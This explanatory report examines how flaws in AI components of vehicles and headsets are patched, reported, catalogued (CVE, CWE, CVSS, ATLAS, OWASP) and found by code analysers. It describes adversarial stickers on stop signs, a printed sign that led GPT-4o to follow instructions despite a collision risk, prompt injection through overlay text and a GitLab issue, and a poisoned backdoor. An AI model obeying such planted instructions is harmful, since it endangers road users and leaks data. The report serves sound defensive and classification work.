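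A programmer can often repair a software flaw by adding a missing check. If a driver-assistance model misreads stop signs with stickers on them, engineers might add correctly labeled pictures of such signs to the training data and retrain the model. But retraining changes weights that the model also uses for ordinary signs, so it can introduce new errors. It is faster to leave the model unchanged and compare its output with another source, such as a map of known stop signs. This limits the harm, but stickers can still fool the system where the map is incomplete.

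The retrained model then needs far more testing than a typical patch. If the sticker fails in all 100 independent test approaches to the sign, its true success rate could still be as high as 3%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the manufacturer needs 299 approaches without a successful attack. It also has to check that the model still recognizes ordinary signs. If retraining raised the share of missed signs from 0.5% to 1%, the manufacturer would need nearly 5,000 pictures for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a standard comparison.

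Even then, the manufacturer has tested only one sticker. An attacker could optimise a new one for the retrained model, so the manufacturer also has to repeat the search for effective stickers, and nobody can list every sticker that might fool a model. Software repairs can also be incomplete, as with vLLM's leaking error messages, but in that case the developers could trace every route by which the program returned an error.

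This difficulty is one reason why OpenAI's policy directs model safety issues away from its bug bounty. The company argues that these issues are not separate flaws it can fix directly. There is little public evidence on how other vendors handle such repairs. Piao and colleagues recount an older case in which researchers told providers of commercial language models about an attack that used invisible changes to text. The researchers received little response, and most providers did not fix the problem at the time.

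### Legal reporting duties

Vehicles and headsets are subject to different rules. Two United Nations regulations, R155 and R156, require carmakers to have management systems for cybersecurity and software updates before a vehicle type can be approved (Help Net Security, *Connected cars are racing ahead, but security is stuck in neutral*, 2025). Where R155 applies, as in the European Union, manufacturers must also report their monitoring results, including new attacks, to the approval authority at least once a year.

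R155's practical effect is disputed. David Brumley, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who also runs the security company Mayhem, told Help Net Security that carmakers treat R155 as a report to write rather than a reason to act. He said Audi's cars had shipped with well-known vulnerabilities until at least 2024.

The United States doesn't apply R155, but a carmaker must notify the federal road safety agency within five working days of determining that a flaw is a safety defect. In 2015, Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles over a software flaw after researchers remotely interfered with a Jeep Cherokee's driving functions.

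Headsets sold in the European Union come under the Cyber Resilience Act, which exempts vehicles covered by the EU's type-approval rules. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability in their products that they know attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other protective measure becoming available. Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, but the final report is due a month after the second notification.

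These deadlines don't apply to a flaw that only researchers have demonstrated. If Apple received the report on its avatars today, it would not have to send the 24-hour warning unless it learned that an attacker had used the method. If an attack on a car or headset exposes personal data, EU privacy law generally gives the company responsible for the data 72 hours to notify the data protection authority. An attack that only makes a model give a wrong answer is less clearly covered, partly because experts disagree about whether a model flaw counts as a vulnerability.

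## How vulnerabilities are classified and counted

Anyone who reports a flaw in an AI component usually has to describe it in the terms of a public catalogue. The oldest catalogues were built around programming errors, while newer ones cover only AI. Because they record different things, a flaw that fits one catalogue well may not fit another at all.

### What the six schemes record

A CVE number identifies one publicly disclosed vulnerability. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), authorised organisations assign the numbers so that people discussing a vulnerability can be sure they mean the same one. The number doesn't indicate how urgent the flaw is, as speakers stressed at a July forum of the CVE Program (2026).

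CWE is a list of weakness types. Its entries range from very abstract ones, called pillars and classes, to more specific ones, called bases and variants. MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains the list, prefers base entries for classifying real vulnerabilities.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a vulnerability from 0 to 10. Its base score combines how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw with the harm to confidentiality (keeping data secret), integrity (keeping data correct) and availability (keeping the system running). Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9.0 or more are critical.

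The other three schemes concern AI. NIST AI 100-2, the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and access. MITRE ATLAS lists attackers' techniques. It separates preparation, such as reading a company's published research, from the attack itself (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025, *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*). The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, published by a non-profit security foundation, lists ten risks of applications that use language models. One is excessive agency, which means giving a model more autonomy or permissions than is safe.

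### The CWE entries for adversarial inputs and prompt injection

Version 4.20 of CWE, released on 30 April 2026, contains 944 weaknesses. MITRE's new overview, *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, lists 17 of them, but only four are specific to AI. They cover adversarial inputs (CWE-1039), unchecked output from generative models (CWE-1426), prompt injection (CWE-1427) and unsuitable settings for generating output (CWE-1434). The other 13 are ordinary weaknesses such as unsafe unpickling.

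MITRE's CWE-1039 applies to a product that recognises images, sounds or other complex data but doesn't properly handle inputs altered to cause a wrong result. The entry dates from 2018 and gives altered road signs and road markings as an example. It is a class with no more specific entries below it, so a sticker on a stop sign, a false cluster of LiDAR points and an altered recording would all get the same number. People may use it only after careful review.

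CWE-1427, a base entry added in November 2024, covers products that build prompts in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish the developer's instructions from a user's input. MITRE warns in *CWE-1427* that a different entry may fit better if the text came from an untrusted third party, as in indirect prompt injection, or if the problem is jailbreaking. This exception is large because printed signs, booking replies and virtual text in a headset are all third-party content.

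The two entries also overlap. CWE-1039 lists jailbreaking a chatbot as another example and labels it prompt injection, while CWE-1427 is in a different part of the tree, under command injection. Two analysts could therefore file the same attack in different places. MITRE acknowledges that common attacks on AI are still hard to distinguish from the weaknesses behind them.

In one of the examples for CWE-1427, a program prompts a chatbot to compare two CWE entries, and an attacker adds an instruction after one of the numbers. The programmer can fix this by accepting only the letters "CWE", a hyphen and digits. This fix doesn't work for a driving model, because street scenes have no such fixed format.

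Neither CWE number appears often in vulnerability records. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a listing from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, shows 29 vulnerabilities that reference CWE-1427. GCVE's *CWE-1039*, from a related European database, shows six for the adversarial-input entry.

### Three cases under each scheme

The table classifies the vLLM video flaw, CHAI's printed sign and the faint text that changed product data in XR-Objects. Only the vLLM flaw has an official CVE number and score. The other entries give the closest match under each scheme's definitions.

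| Scheme | vLLM video flaw | Sign that redirects a driving model | Overlay that alters product data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE | CVE-2026-22778 | None reported | None reported |
| CWE | Out-of-bounds write (CWE-787) and sensitive data in an error message (CWE-209) | CWE-1039 or CWE-1427, neither exact | CWE-1427, plus unverified origin of data (CWE-345) |
| CVSS | 9.8, critical | No official score | No official score |
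| NIST AI 100-2 | Supply-chain weakness in third-party code | Indirect prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection |
| MITRE ATLAS | Exploit public-facing application | LLM prompt injection | LLM prompt injection |
| OWASP | Supply chain | Prompt injection, and excessive agency if the answer controls the car | Prompt injection and improper output handling |

The sign attack is hard to classify in CWE. In one test by Burbano and colleagues, GPT-4o noticed the danger of a collision and still followed the sign. CWE-1039 describes mistaking one object for another, which GPT-4o didn't do, and CWE-1427 may not cover instructions in third-party text. For the overlay, CWE-345 describes the integration flaw better than either AI entry does, because the application never checked whether the text in its screenshot came from the real world. The web page *Prompt Injection*, which compares the schemes,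 links this attack to six CWE entries but only one ATLAS technique.

### What the schemes cannot express

A CVE record lists affected versions. That works for vLLM, where version 0.14.0 has the decoder flaw and 0.14.1 doesn't. But successive versions of a model often differ only in how often an attack works, so calling one "affected" or "unaffected" would be misleading.

CVSS has a similar problem, which its formula makes visible. In version 3.1, for a flaw whose effects stay within the vulnerable component, the base score is the sum of

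impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

and

exploitability = 8.22 × V × K × P × U,

rounded up to one decimal place. C, I and A stand for harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and each is 0, 0.22 or 0.56. V depends on how the attacker reaches the target, K on the complexity of the attack, P on the privileges needed and U on whether a user has to help.

Suppose anyone can exploit a flaw over the network without a password, special conditions or a user's help, and can take complete control. C, I and A are then each 0.56, so the impact is 5.87. V, P and U are each 0.85 and K is 0.77, so the exploitability is 3.89. The total of 9.76 rounds up to 9.8, the score in vLLM's advisory.

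The printed sign's impact is 3.60 if we assume serious harm to integrity only, since the model gives a wrong command but leaks nothing and keeps running. V is hard to choose because the attacker neither touches the device, as "physical" access (0.2) requires, nor sends data through a network, as "network" access (0.85) requires. With the other values unchanged, the score is 4.6 (medium risk) if the analyst chooses physical access and 7.5 (high risk) if they choose network access.

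The formula also doesn't include an attack success rate. A sign that works on 80% of approaches and one that works on 8% get the same score if the analyst assigns both the same complexity. The formula doesn't measure injury either. CVSS 4.0 lets a supplier note a danger to people, but this note doesn't change the base score. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) proposes two remedies: scores that change over time and impact measures designed for AI.

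*A Comprehensive Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Taxonomy* (Pispa and Halunen, 2024) suggests a seven-step scale for how far an attack pushes a system from its intended behaviour. The scale runs from a system that still works correctly to one that carries out the attacker's wishes beyond the limits its designers set. It would distinguish a sign that confuses a driving model from one that controls its choice, but it wouldn't show how often the attack succeeds.

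NIST AI 100-2 and ATLAS describe what the attacker does rather than how the product fails. For example, CHAI's sign gets the same label whether the car obeys the model or an independent collision check rejects the command. Pispa and Halunen add that one vulnerability can enable several attack techniques, so it has no single unambiguous place in ATLAS. Foundjem and colleagues compared ATLAS with published research and a database of AI incidents, and report that it omits threats such as attacks that copy a commercial model using its answers.

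The OWASP list covers only applications that use language models, so it has no category for attacks on an ordinary traffic-sign detector, such as a sticker that may cause a car to miss a sign.

### How many CVEs concern AI

The number of AI vulnerabilities depends heavily on what counts as one. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, analysed about 128,000 CVEs from 2021 to 2025. One language-model agent classified each CVE as a non-AI flaw, a traditional flaw in the AI supply chain, or "adversarial AI", meaning a flaw that involves attacks on AI itself. A second agent criticised the classification.

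About 1.57% of the CVEs, or roughly 2,000, were relevant to AI. About two thirds of these were traditional supply-chain flaws (1.05% of all CVEs), and the rest were adversarial (0.52%). At such low rates, small labelling errors can distort the counts. If the system wrongly labelled 0.5% of the 126,000 non-AI records as adversarial, it would produce 630 false entries, nearly as many as the 670 or so adversarial flaws it found.

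The security company Trend Micro gives a much larger number. In *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues searched a database of 330,239 CVEs and counted 6,086 AI-related ones from 2018 to 2025, using keywords to select candidates and a language model to check them. That is 2.7% of the 224,808 CVEs in their yearly totals. Dividing by the whole database gives 1.8%, which understates the share because the database also contains records from outside those eight years.

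For 2021 to 2025, the period Maugeri studied, they count 5,513 of 167,160 CVEs, or 3.3%, which is about twice his share. The main reason is probably that they include graphics processors and their drivers, which account for 3,127 of the 6,086 CVEs they count over all eight years. A faulty graphics driver can let an attacker take over a server that trains models, but the same driver may run on a computer used only for games. Without this category, 2,959 CVEs remain, or 1.3% of all CVEs from those eight years.

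Fluency Security's *State of AI Vulnerability 2025* (2025) uses a very narrow definition, so it counts only four AI-related CVEs in 2024, all of them prompt injections, while Trend Micro counts 1,583 for the same year. Fluency's count is clearly too low even for its own subject, AI frameworks and their implementations, because it omits CVE-2024-50050, the unsafe unpickling in Meta's Llama Stack.

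The growth in these counts is also hard to interpret. In Trend Micro's data, AI-related CVEs rose from 194 in 2020 to 539 in 2021, largely because Google audited its TensorFlow machine-learning library, not because the software became that much more dangerous. From 2024 to 2025, AI-related CVEs increased by 34.6% and all CVEs by 17.9%. If AI-related CVEs had grown at the same rate as all CVEs, there would have been about 1,870 in 2025 instead of 2,130.

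Only 3,257 of the 6,086 vulnerabilities that Girnus and colleagues counted had a severity score. Of these, 1,593 were rated high or critical, which is 49% of the scored vulnerabilities but 26% of the total. Their ranking of weakness types covers only the 664 records that had a CWE entry. The most common type was cross-site scripting, an old web flaw that lets an attacker run code in another user's browser.

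### The 295 GitHub advisories

Security advisories for open-source software describe individual flaws in more detail. For *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) collected 295 GitHub advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mentioned language models or related software. The researchers read the documentation of the 133 affected packages and found that 84 existed mainly to run or coordinate language models, 16 were common supporting tools, and 33 had little to do with language models.

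The advisories referred to 99 different CWE entries. Code injection was the most common, with 24 cases. Command injection and unsafe deserialization (the flaw behind the pickle attacks) had 22 each. The researchers found no new class of programming weakness specific to language models.

They then randomly sampled 100 advisories from the first two groups of packages. Two people independently classified the advisories using the OWASP list and agreed closely. An advisory could have more than one label.

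| OWASP risk | Advisories out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Supply chain | 44 |
| Excessive agency | 20 |
| Prompt injection | 18 |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 17 |
| Unbounded consumption of resources | 17 |
| Improper output handling | 12 |
| Data and model poisoning | 7 |
| Weaknesses in vectors and embeddings | 1 |
| Leaked system prompts, misinformation | 0 |

The OWASP labels show how an attacker can reach an ordinary flaw through a model. In one advisory, an attacker's text influenced the input that a model passed to a tool, and the software used that input in a command without checking it. CWE records only the command injection, while the OWASP labels add the prompt injection, the unchecked output and the excessive permissions. These three labels appeared together in seven advisories, and 37 of the 100 advisories had more than one label.

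The finding of no new weakness classes is weaker than it appears, because the researchers counted CWE numbers that others had already assigned from an existing list. A new kind of flaw would get the nearest old number. The CWE entry for prompt injection existed throughout the period, but it can have appeared in at most three of the 18 advisories labelled as prompt injection, since the researchers list every combination of label and CWE number that occurred four or more times and this one is missing. Command injection accounted for five of the 18 and cross-site scripting for four.

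"Supply chain" is also a very broad label here, because other software depends on most of these packages and almost any flaw in them can spread to another product. The sample includes only open-source packages with published advisories, so it excludes the driver-assistance models in production cars and the assistants in commercial headsets.

### Whether a model flaw is a vulnerability

According to NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, CVE policy covers only weaknesses in a product that violate a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. NVIDIA argues that a model fooled by an adversarial example is still working as designed, because it applies its parameters as trained. The company proposes asking whether the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that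 a CVE number would help users find and repair it. NVIDIA's answer to both is almost always no, because every model is open to some attack of this kind.

On this view, the fault lies in the application that gives an attacker access to the model or fails to check the model's inputs and outputs. NVIDIA compares this to SQL injection, where the fault is in the program that passes on an unsafe query, not in the database that runs it. According to minutes of the CVE Board, the CVE Program's AI working group similarly holds that most issues arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves.

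According to GCVE's *CWE 1427*, CVE-2024-3303 could let an attacker use prompt injection to steal the contents of a private issue in GitLab, a platform for software development. The record is much more useful than one for the language model would have been. It lists GitLab as the affected product and gives the versions that fix the flaw, so administrators know what to install.

The comparison with databases is limited, however, because language models don't separate commands from the user's text. A programmer can send a database the two separately, so that it never runs the text as a command. An application that uses a language model can limit the damage, but it can't remove the weakness by handling its input correctly.

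NVIDIA's advice to restrict and monitor access also suits an online service better than a car. A provider can block an account that sends thousands of suspicious queries, but a car has to process images of whatever is beside the road.

Some model flaws are more specific than NVIDIA assumes in its second question. In tests by Wang and colleagues, two patterns hid a stop sign from one production car every time but failed on the other cars tested. All sign-recognition models may be vulnerable to some pattern, but owners of that car would still benefit from knowing about these two. NVIDIA's reasoning would allow a CVE for this flaw if the affected product were the car's driver-assistance software rather than its model weights.

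Recognition errors have been classified as vulnerabilities before. CVE-2025-26644, one of the six vulnerabilities listed under CWE-1039, lets an attacker get past Windows Hello, Microsoft's login system. A login system is meant to keep other people out, so a recognition error that lets them in breaks a clear security guarantee. Driver-assistance systems are not guaranteed to recognise every sign, so it is harder to decide when an error counts as a vulnerability.

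The one possible exception NVIDIA allows for models themselves is a backdoor planted through poisoned training data, because the compromised weights are a specific file that people can identify and replace. VillainNet's backdoored SuperNet would qualify, but an ordinary network that misreads a sticker would not, even if both made a car miss the same sign.

For CWE, MITRE instead defines weaknesses by insecure behaviour, whether it results from design, code, configuration or data. A model that works exactly as trained can therefore still have a weakness, even if nobody assigns it a CVE number. Much of the dispute is about the purpose of CVE numbers. Most model flaws don't belong in the CVE catalogue if administrators are meant to use it only to identify which versions to replace, but many do if it should also be used to warn people that a product fails under known conditions.

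### Why advisory counts can't settle the dispute

The small share of model flaws in public records seems to support NVIDIA's position, but it depends on how many flaws ever reach those records. Let M be the number of model flaws and S the number of software flaws in AI products, and let m and s be the chances that a flaw of each kind gets a record. The ratio in the catalogue is

(M × m) / (S × s).

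Maugeri's figures give about half as many recorded model flaws as recorded software flaws, if his adversarial category roughly represents model flaws. The actual ratio is the same if both kinds are equally likely to be recorded, but if a software flaw is 30 times as likely to be recorded, there are 15 times as many model flaws as software flaws. The count fits both cases, and nobody has measured how likely either kind is to be recorded.

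There are good reasons to think m is much smaller. Piao and colleagues found that more vendors exclude jailbreaks from their reporting policies than accept them. Academic researchers often publish an attack on a model without requesting a CVE number. The argument is also circular if the organisations that assign these numbers follow NVIDIA's rule, because the rule itself keeps model flaws out of the count.

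Separate databases haven't filled the gap. According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), AVID, an open database of AI vulnerabilities, had 40 public entries, 13 from 2022 and 27 from 2023. It focuses on model development, so an attack on a finished product, such as CHAI's sign, falls outside its main scope.

The counts are better evidence about software flaws, because each record documents a real flaw. They show that AI products still need conventional security work, but not that such work is enough.

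### RAND's 2026 proposal

In *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, published by the research organisation RAND on 30 July 2026, Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) divided generative AI systems into components, from the training data through the layers of the network to the user interface. They identified 31 classes of vulnerability across these components. Most of the classes differ fundamentally from traditional software flaws.

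This doesn't contradict the GitHub study, because the two teams counted different things. Shifat and colleagues counted reported flaws in software packages, while RAND's researchers identified where weaknesses can arise in a system's design. The number 31 therefore doesn't measure how often each class occurs, but it does show how coarse CWE still is, with only four entries specific to AI.

Alhajjar and colleagues call these weaknesses vulnerabilities but recommend treating some of them as structural risks rather than patchable bugs. They accept much of NVIDIA's premise that such weaknesses come from how models learn and can persist across versions. Unlike NVIDIA, they conclude that developers should manage the risk through design safeguards, limits on use and continuous monitoring. They consider training data the greatest overall risk because a weakness planted there can spread to every product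 built on the model.

They also recommend tests that account for attacks that work only some of the time, which would address the lack of success rates in CVE and CVSS. But their framework covers only generative AI, so it would include a vision-language model that drives but not a conventional sign detector or a LiDAR model.

RAND does not settle which AI weaknesses belong in existing catalogues or how to classify them, but it calls for clear criteria to decide both. A record for CHAI's sign could, for example, include the driving software and model version, the success rate, the test conditions and, in place of the usual patch, a recommendation for an independent collision check.

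## What tools that inspect code, dependencies and model files detect

Most AI-related flaws in the CVE catalogue are ordinary software flaws. Developers can look for these before release with tools that inspect the code, the list of third-party packages or the model files. In published tests on driving software and machine-learning libraries, individual tools found between none and about three quarters of the known flaws.

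### How a tool follows untrusted data

Static analysis examines source code without running it. Suppose a LiDAR has 64 lasers and labels each measurement with the number of the laser that took it. The sensor driver, the program that unpacks the data, uses this number to look up a correction in a 64-entry table. The number is stored in one byte, which can hold any value from 0 to 255. If the driver doesn't check the number, a packet containing 200 makes the driver read memory well past the end of the table. The driver may then crash or use whatever it reads there to correct a distance.

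A static analyser finds this by tracing data from a source, where untrusted data enters, to a sink, an operation that is dangerous if the data is unchecked. Here the source is the network packet and the sink is the table lookup. The tool marks the packet's contents as untrusted, along with every variable that receives a value from them, including across function calls. If a marked value reaches the lookup and no statement on the way has limited it to the range 0 to 63, the tool reports the whole path. The same rule works for a radar driver or a video decoder, because it depends only on the form of the code.

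The tool can raise a false alarm because the check is in a function it can't examine, or miss a flaw because the value passes through a messaging system that its rules don't cover. Better engineering can reduce these errors but not eliminate them, because no program can correctly decide such questions about all programs (Rice's theorem).

### Why a misread sign gives the tool nothing to match

Suppose a sticker makes a sign-recognition model classify a 30 km/h sign as 80 km/h. The camera image is the source, and its pixels influence every number the network calculates. A static analyser would therefore mark the model's output as untrusted for every image, including those the model classifies correctly.

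A useful rule has to match something that is present in unsafe code and absent from safe code. The program runs the same multiplications and additions whether the model reads a speed-limit sign as 30 or 80, so a rule that inspects only code can't distinguish the two cases. The difference is in the pixels and the weights.

A rule could still report any program that passes the model's answer to the planner without checking it. That would help to find integration flaws, such as the lack of a check that would reject a speed limit of 800. But a check for plausible values would accept both 30 and 80, so it wouldn't catch the model mistaking one for the other. Comparing the answer with a map might reveal that error. A static analyser could confirm that the program makes this comparison, but not that the map is correct.

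### The CodeQL study of Autoware, AirSim and Apollo

CodeQL, a static analyser from GitHub, converts a program into a database that records its structure, the order in which statements can run and how values move between them. Researchers search the database with queries that each describe a type of weakness. For C++, CodeQL has to monitor the compiler as it builds the program, so researchers testing an old release have to recreate the libraries and settings used at the time.

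Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Security Weaknesses in Autonomous Driving Systems*, did this for 20 releases, from 2018 to 2024, of three open-source projects. Autoware and Apollo are complete self-driving systems, and AirSim is a simulator from Microsoft. The researchers chose 37 categories of query, mostly from CWE's and OWASP's lists of the most serious weaknesses. The categories include integer overflow, SQL injection and passwords written into the code, but none covers the behaviour of a model, so the study couldn't have found a model flaw in any of these projects.

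The findings covered only 12 types of weakness. Integer overflow accounted for 59.6% of the findings and improper input validation for 16.1%. These shares mostly reflect Apollo, which averaged about 200 findings per release, compared with about ten for Autoware and eight for AirSim. Cheng and colleagues also added up the findings from all releases, so a flaw present in five releases counts five times.

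They conclude that the flaws cluster in modules related to perception, the parts that sense the surroundings. In Apollo, however, the flaws cluster mainly in the code that receives and unpacks data. Its sensor drivers averaged 71 findings per release and a library for satellite positioning 69, while the perception module itself averaged 17. Such drivers constantly perform operations like the table lookup in the LiDAR example.

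The researchers take the categories without findings as a sign that the projects are well protected against those weaknesses. They may be right, but a query also finds nothing if it can't trace how a particular program passes data.

### From a warning to an exploitable flaw

A warning means only that the code matches a pattern. An attacker can exploit the flaw only if they can supply the dangerous value and the result does some harm. Three of the findings that Cheng and colleagues describe differ greatly in how exploitable they are.

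In Autoware, a function trims a rectangular region to fit inside an image. It adds the region's starting position and width, then compares the sum with the image's width. In an image 640 pixels wide, a region that starts at pixel 600 and is 100 pixels wide gives a sum of 700, so the function cuts the region's width to 40. If the numbers are 32-bit integers and the starting position is 4,294,967,290, the sum wraps round to 94 and the check passes. No camera produces such a position, so an attacker would need to send the function a false message. Comparing the region's width with the space remaining in the image avoids the faulty addition.

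Apollo's code subtracted the required number of laps from the number completed and tested whether the result was at least zero. The subtraction used unsigned numbers, which cannot be negative, so the test always passed. With one lap completed and three required, the result was a very large positive number instead of −2. This is a real programming error, but an attacker may have no way to exploit it.

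In the third case, Apollo joined several pieces of text into a command that deletes a folder, then ran it. CodeQL reported that one piece comes from a setting on the computer that gives the location of the user's home folder. Anyone who can change that setting can often run commands already. The command also contains the name of a test scenario, which would be more dangerous if an outsider could supply it.

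Two of the researchers independently checked a subset of the findings. Their agreement was 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement, but the paper doesn't report how many warnings they judged false. The study therefore gives no precision (the share of warnings that are correct). It also gives no recall (the share of all flaws that the tool found), because nobody knows how many flaws the projects contain.

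Cheng and colleagues reported two issues to Autoware's developers and four to Apollo's. Autoware's developers fixed both within a month, but the paper gives no outcome for the Apollo issues. The researchers sent nothing to AirSim's team, which hadn't responded to developers for more than six months. They did not demonstrate any effect on driving. They treat the quick repairs as evidence that the flaws affect how a vehicle performs, but a developer may fix a one-line error simply because it is easy.

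### How the choice of analyser changes the count

In *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Supply Chain for Autonomous Vehicles*, Haque, Erfan and colleagues (2025) ran three simpler analysers on Apollo, openpilot and Autoware Core, a smaller part of the Autoware project. Flawfinder searches C and C++ code for functions that programmers often misuse. Bandit looks for risky patterns in Python, and Semgrep checks code in many languages against a set of rules.

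| Tool | Apollo | Autoware Core | openpilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawfinder (C and C++) | 604 | 26 | 310 |
| Bandit (Python) | 121 | 9 | 1,179 |
| Semgrep (several languages) | 71 | 7 | 57 |

The totals count warnings that nobody validated, so they can't be used to rank the projects by security. Openpilot's 1,179 Python warnings may be less alarming than they look, because most carry the CWE number for poor handling of unusual conditions, which Bandit assigns to every "assert" statement, among other things. Programmers routinely use these statements in tests. The paper's table lists 1,179 vulnerable Python files in openpilot, but the researchers scanned only 481, so the figure must refer to warnings.

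The tools also differ in which weakness they report most often. Semgrep's most frequent warning was for command injection (34 of 135). Flawfinder mostly reported unsafe copying of data in memory, and CodeQL reported integer overflow. Each result partly reflects the rules that come with the tool. Of the categories that Cheng and colleagues planned to test, CodeQL had rules for 27 in C++ and Flawfinder for nine. More rules allow a tool to find more kinds of flaw, but don't make its warnings more accurate.

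### Dependency scanners

A dependency scanner lists the third-party packages that a program uses, with their versions, and compares this list, often called a software bill of materials (SBOM), with databases of published vulnerabilities. It doesn't look for new flaws. If an advisory covers all versions of a package before 3.1.7 and the program uses 2.7.4, the scanner reports a match.

Haque and colleagues scanned the same three projects with Semgrep and, separately, with Microsoft's SBOM tool combined with the Grype scanner. The two methods gave similar results for Apollo. Semgrep reported 91 issues among 1,515 dependencies, and Grype found known vulnerabilities in 84 of 1,532 components, ten of them critical. For openpilot, Semgrep reported one issue and Grype reported three.

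Neither tool found anything in Autoware Core, but Semgrep scanned none of its dependencies, so the clean result doesn't show whether they are vulnerable. Autoware declares its packages in the format of ROS 2, a software framework for robots, which may be why the scanner didn't recognise them. It helps to check how many packages a tool examined before relying on such a report.

A match also doesn't mean that an attacker can reach the flaw. The critical and high-severity examples from Apollo's Grype scan are all JavaScript packages, so they probably belong to its web-based display rather than to the code that steers the car. Semgrep tries to narrow the list by marking a dependency as reachable when the program uses the affected part. One of Apollo's critical matches, in the package ejs, scored 93.5% in EPSS, a public forecast of how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw within 30 days. That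 forecast covers every product that uses the package, and doesn't estimate the risk to Apollo in particular.

Scanners can miss software bundled inside a package. In the vLLM video attack, the faulty decoder was in a copy of FFmpeg included with OpenCV. A scanner that only reads the list of Python packages records OpenCV's version and may miss FFmpeg. It can still report the flaw once an advisory names the affected versions of vLLM. Most model flaws have no such advisory, because organisations rarely assign CVE numbers to them. A car maker could therefore install a sign-recognition model with a well-known weakness and get a dependency report that lists no problems.

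### Machine-learning libraries and fuzzing

Libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow run the models in many products, so an error in one of them can affect all of those products. In 2023, Shiri Harzevili, Shin and colleagues, in *Automatic Static Vulnerability Detection for Machine Learning Libraries*, tested five static analysers on 410 flaws that developers had already fixed in four such libraries. The tools were Flawfinder, RATS, Cppcheck, Infer and the Clang Static Analyzer. Together they found about 1% of the flaws. The paper gives the number found as five in one place and four in another, and its table lists six different files, but even six would be less than 1.5%. In earlier research on 27 ordinary programs, static analysers had found between 20% and 53% of flaws.

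Even these few successes are doubtful. In one case, TensorFlow's developers fixed a flaw by raising a memory limit from 2,048 to 8,192 kilobytes. Flawfinder flagged the right line, but only because it contained a function whose name resembles that of a risky C function. The corrected line contains the same function, so Flawfinder would still flag it.

The tools missed many flaws because they had no rules for the libraries' own functions. For example, one TensorFlow function reads the second and third dimensions of its input arrays. The assumption that the arrays have that many dimensions is written in the code comments, but nothing checks it. A rule could describe this error, much like the unchecked table lookup, if someone specified which functions read a dimension and which check it.

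The result doesn't apply to every static analyser. The researchers did not test CodeQL, and they ran the tools only on the files that each repair changed, which can hide where a dangerous value came from. They also defined vulnerability broadly enough to include performance problems.

Fuzzing can find such errors without a rule for each function. A fuzzer runs the program many times with unusual or malformed inputs and records crashes. Developers usually add a sanitizer, which stops the program as soon as it reads or writes outside the memory it has reserved. Calling the TensorFlow function with a one-dimensional array could expose the faulty assumption in a single run.

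AI libraries are hard to fuzz because the inputs must be strange enough to cause an error but valid enough to pass the first checks. For example, a program can multiply two matrices only if the number of columns in the first equals the number of rows in the second. If a fuzzer picks each dimension at random from 1 to 100, about one pair in 100 fits, and the library rejects the rest before it does any multiplication. Fuzzers for AI libraries therefore need to follow the rules for shapes and number types while breaking one of them at a time. Some researchers use language models to write the test programs.

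A fuzzer that waits for a crash won't notice a misread sign, because the program finishes normally and returns a valid answer.

### Language models as code reviewers

*LLMSec-AV* (Haque, Dasgupta and Rahman, September 2026) tests whether language models can find flaws that fixed rules miss. It first sorts weaknesses in self-driving software into 18 classes. Static rules can express 12 of them, including the use of an unchecked message field as a table index.

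Another of the twelve concerns NaN ("not a number"), the value computers use for undefined results such as zero divided by zero. Any test of whether NaN is larger or smaller than another number comes out false. If a controller lowers steering commands that are above a maximum and raises those below a minimum, a NaN command therefore passes both checks and reaches the steering. A rule can report code that uses a value from a message without first testing for NaN.

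The other six classes depend on information that isn't in the code's structure:

- using a vehicle's state after it has changed since the last check
- confusing units or coordinate systems
- acting on data that is too old
- leaving a safety-critical interface without authentication
- trusting unverified messages from other vehicles or remote systems
- reacting unsafely when a sensor or component fails

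For example, an angle of 10 degrees is about 0.17 radians, so confusing the two units changes a command by a factor of 57. A compiler does not distinguish between them, because both are ordinary numbers used in the same calculation.

The researchers tested 161 functions from Autoware, 41 of them chosen because they contained a known weakness. They identified 46 weak locations from developers' later repairs, and counted a warning as correct if it was within ten lines of a weak location. They ran two openly available language models, Codestral 22B and gpt-oss 20B, on the functions with and without the taxonomy. They also ran four static analysers on the same code, two of them with extra rules for vehicle software.

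The table shows each tool's recall and the recall it would have had if its warnings had been scattered at random over the code it reported on. Precision is the share of warnings near a known weak location.

| Tool | Warnings | Recall | Recall by chance | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codestral with taxonomy | 351 | 76.1% | 38.4% | 14.5% |
| Codestral alone | 259 | 69.6% | 32.7% | 15.8% |
| gpt-oss with taxonomy | 97 | 43.5% | 13.7% | 18.6% |
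| gpt-oss alone | 89 | 21.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| Cppcheck | 1,301 | 2.2% | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| CodeQL with extra rules | 692 | 0% | 6.1% | 0% |
| Semgrep with extra rules | 131 | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Clang Static Analyzer | 65 | 0% | 0.8% | 0% |

Unlike the static analysers, the language models clearly did better than chance. Most of the advantage came from the models themselves, since Codestral found almost as much without the taxonomy. The taxonomy mainly helped to classify the warnings. Codestral assigned 82% of its warnings to a class with the taxonomy and none without it.

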